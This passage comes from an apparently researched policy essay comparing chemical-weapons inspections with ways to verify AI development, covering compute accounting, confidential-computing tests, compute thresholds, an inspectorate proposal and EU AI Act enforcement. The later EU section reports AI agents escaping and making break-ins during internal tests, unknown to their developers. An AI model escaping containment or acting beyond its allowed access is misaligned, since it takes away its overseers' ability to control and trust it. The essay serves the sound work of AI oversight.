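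| Test results | Samples analysed for scheduled chemicals | Tests for dangerous abilities | A test can miss an ability |
| Threshold | Tonnes or kilograms a year | Computing operations, or a test score | The computing needed keeps falling |
| Protection of secrets | Managed access, papers locked up on site | Tests that run on protected hardware | A hostile state might break the protection |

Inspectors could adapt the mass balance to computing. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips average 40 per cent of that speed. Over 90 days they would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company declared one training run of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would ask what the other two-thirds were for.

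The answer might well be innocent, since the same chips are also used to run experiments and answer customers' questions. But the calculation is much looser than a chemical one. If the chips averaged 45 per cent of their top speed, they performed nearly 4 × 10²⁴ more operations than the inspectors thought, equal to over a third of the declared run. Inspectors would therefore need to see what the chips were used for as well as how heavily they were used. Daley lists chip inventories, the connections between chips, their rate of use, network traffic and the training work itself as evidence inspectors might ask for.

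A company could also train a model at a site it never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for such sites with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' documents, news reports and inspections of suspicious buildings. These methods work less well if a developer spreads its training across many small clusters. Whistleblowers could still report the work, and governments could trace chips from one owner to the next.

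*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten detection methods by whether they need little or no access to the suspected country, its consent, or rules about the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that inspecting data centres in person, as the OPCW does chemical plants, can often substitute for them.

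### How a company could protect its weights and code

A chemical manufacturer can let inspectors walk past its reactors without revealing its process. An AI company risks more from an inspection, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Weights resemble a biotechnology company's microbe in this way, since anyone who takes a sample of the microbe can grow more of it.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a way for inspectors to test a model without seeing it. The company and the inspectors first agree on software to carry out the test. The software runs on the company's private data inside specially protected chips; this technique is called confidential computing. The inspectors receive the result and evidence that the right software ran on the right data, but not the data itself. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated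 a version in which each side kept its information secret.

Inspectors also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a company that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass them.

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a serious effort by the United States or China to break it. For more sensitive cases, he suggests a data centre that both sides oversee. The company's chips would produce a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that identifies data without revealing it. The company would later bring the data to the shared centre for testing, where the seal would show whether anyone had changed it. Harack thinks a more complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

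Even very limited answers can reveal sensitive information. Daley warns that a series of simple reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that future AI systems might extract more from the same stored reports. He wants the inspected company to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The French plant that gave inspectors numbered notebooks in 1989 did so for much the same reason. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state.

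Engineers also need to know which facts governments want to verify. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo asks for this guidance and gives examples, such as whether a model in use has passed certain tests or whether a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo develops verification tools, so it has an interest in governments wanting them, but its request is reasonable because some tools can check only one kind of claim. In the chemical talks, negotiators had a draft treaty before they held trial inspections.

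### A threshold that goes out of date

The inspection threshold of ten tonnes of thiodiglycol corresponds to as much mustard agent today as it did in 1997. A fixed threshold based on computing corresponds to greater AI ability each year, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ operations of training to acquire some dangerous ability, and governments require companies to declare training runs of that size or larger. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, then two years later a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, without having to declare it. That is a ninth of the threshold. If the computing needed falls sixfold a year, the figure after two years is 10²⁵ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²³ operations, one thirty-sixth of the threshold.

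Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives about sixfold, with a range from 1, meaning no fall, to 50.

Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of more computing from that of better methods, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method, and measured how much extra computing alone improved the score. They credited the industry's remaining progress to better methods. The range is wide mainly because only three families of models had enough data, and these implied yearly falls of fourfold,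 fivefold and twentyfold. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least computing that any model has needed to match an existing level of ability. This measure is the most relevant to a threshold because the developers who get under the threshold will mostly be catching up with others. But the figure of 60 depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability, so it is best treated as a warning about how high the rate could be. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing needed falls several-fold each year, "possibly even ten times or more".

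| Yearly fall | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth of the original is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 13 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to guess the rate. If they divided it by three each year when they should have divided it by six, the threshold would be four times too high after two years and 32 times too high after five.

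Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the biggest improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for very small runs it could be as little as 20-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at one scale and multiplies it a thousandfold at another. If gains depend on scale in this way, a developer with little computing power may take longer to fall below the threshold than the table suggests.

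According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. If the largest run today used 10²⁵ operations, the largest in two years would use 25 times as many. A fixed computing threshold would therefore cover more and more harmless models, and it would still miss copies of a dangerous model that took less computing to train.

Raising the threshold would keep inspectors focused on the newest models, which suits an agreement meant to give early warning. Lowering it would help stop a known danger from spreading, but would soon subject small companies and universities to inspection. Governments would probably need two thresholds, or one based on what a model can do.

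Daley defends using the amount of computing in training as a measure, but only for the near term. Newer models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer a question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise treats computing as a stand-in. The report says that an international body might ideally approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that a particular system is safe, but that the science is too undeveloped for this.

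### The Uppsala proposal

In June 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposed a new international inspectorate for AI. The article, published by Uppsala University, models the inspectorate on the OPCW, especially on the way the OPCW involves industry. It leaves aside whether the United States and China would agree to a treaty to create it.

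The proposal draws on a database of 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The two parties to a bilateral treaty nearly always inspected each other. About half of the treaties with many members used inspectors from an international body, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did. These figures show what governments usually chose, but not which arrangement caught more violations.

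The new inspectorate would work in three layers:

- A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with information that companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked odd or a member state asked, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities.
- Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another.

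The automatic trigger makes sense because no CWC member has ever requested a challenge inspection. But someone would have to decide how large a mismatch in the data should set it off. If the data were as inconsistent as the trade figures for scheduled chemicals, a trigger that reacted to every mismatch would lead to inspections nearly everywhere. A government could also still refuse to let the inspectors in.

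Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three cautions about their own comparison. The first is that civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI. They write that "Sarin has no civilian use", while a cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. But this compares a finished weapon with a piece of equipment. Very few of the industrial sites open to OPCW inspection are Schedule 1 facilities, the category that includes sarin, and nearly all the others handle chemicals with ordinary civilian uses. It is fairer to compare a chip cluster with a thiodiglycol plant or a flexible reactor, which the OPCW has been inspecting since the 1990s.

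Inspectors at a thiodiglycol plant know that misuse would produce mustard agent, and a laboratory can test for it. Once an ink manufacturer has used the thiodiglycol, it can no longer be made into mustard agent. An AI model, by contrast, keeps its dangerous abilities no matter how many lawful customers it serves. AI inspectors would have to judge how dangerous an ability is without any equivalent of a list of banned chemicals.

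Pay could also make it hard to recruit inspectors for AI companies. Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, so it loses experienced people. But even 100 inspectors at $500,000 each would cost only $50 million a year, which governments could afford if they were willing to exceed their usual pay scales. Many of the inspectors could be auditors and electrical engineers, since counting chips does not require knowing how to design a model. A harder problem is that inspectors might hope for a job at the companies they inspect.

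The CWC's 1997 procedures still largely work, but AI abilities change every six to 24 months. CWC members took 22 years to make the first additions to its Schedules of chemicals. An AI treaty would therefore need to let a technical body set and revise thresholds and test methods without new negotiations. Governments would then be accepting inspections under rules they had not yet seen, which chemical companies never had to do.

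### Why the OPCW cannot do it

The OPCW has no authority over AI developers because the CWC covers chemical weapons, not software. Companies have to supply data for declarations because of the chemicals they make or handle, and an AI company may not make or handle any. As Sofi points out, the OPCW cannot require a company in San Francisco to hand over its safety tests or to consult anyone before releasing a model. If an AI company deliberately helped a customer make a nerve agent, national law implementing the CWC might apply.

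Governments could negotiate a separate treaty for AI. As with the CWC, they would then need national laws to apply it to companies. The treaty would also need the support of powerful members. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that Russia blocked tougher action against Syria in the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also have vetoes there.

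The US and China are discussing much more modest measures, none of which involves inspectors. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they plan to exchange methods for testing models before release and have agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers examined what the two governments could verify. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and says some of the available methods are more mature than others. European leaders have publicly gone further. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that 21 countries and the European Commission had called for compulsory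 testing and a possible international oversight body.

### What the European Commission can do

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on companies' goodwill to examine their models. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not made a similar offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

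Since 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Unlike the OPCW, the Commission can penalise a company directly.

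The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and a company can be fined for a misleading answer. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission is building secure test environments but has not announced any evaluations.

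In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their AI agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a new problem for a system of declarations, because a chemical company normally knows what its plant makes, even if it lies about it.

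By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The article says the proceedings could begin that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

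The case may depend on whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the exemption applies, the Commission could examine a model that customers use but might struggle to examine one still in the laboratory. OPCW inspectors, by contrast, can visit a declared plant even if it has sold nothing.

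The Commission also faces political pressure. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission fined Google in July under a different law (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company could respond to strict enforcement by keeping its newest models out of Europe. A chemical manufacturer would find it much harder to escape inspection by moving, because nearly every country belongs to the CWC.

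### State laws in the United States

Sofi notes that neither California's law on risk plans nor New York's forthcoming one specifically covers companies' tests of whether their models could help someone make weapons. Officials can compare a company's conduct with its published plan, but that is a much weaker check than sending inspectors to compare the plan with what is on the company's computers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal more evidence, since each side in an American civil case can demand documents from the other. But a lawsuit follows an incident, whereas most OPCW inspections take place at plants where nothing has gone wrong.
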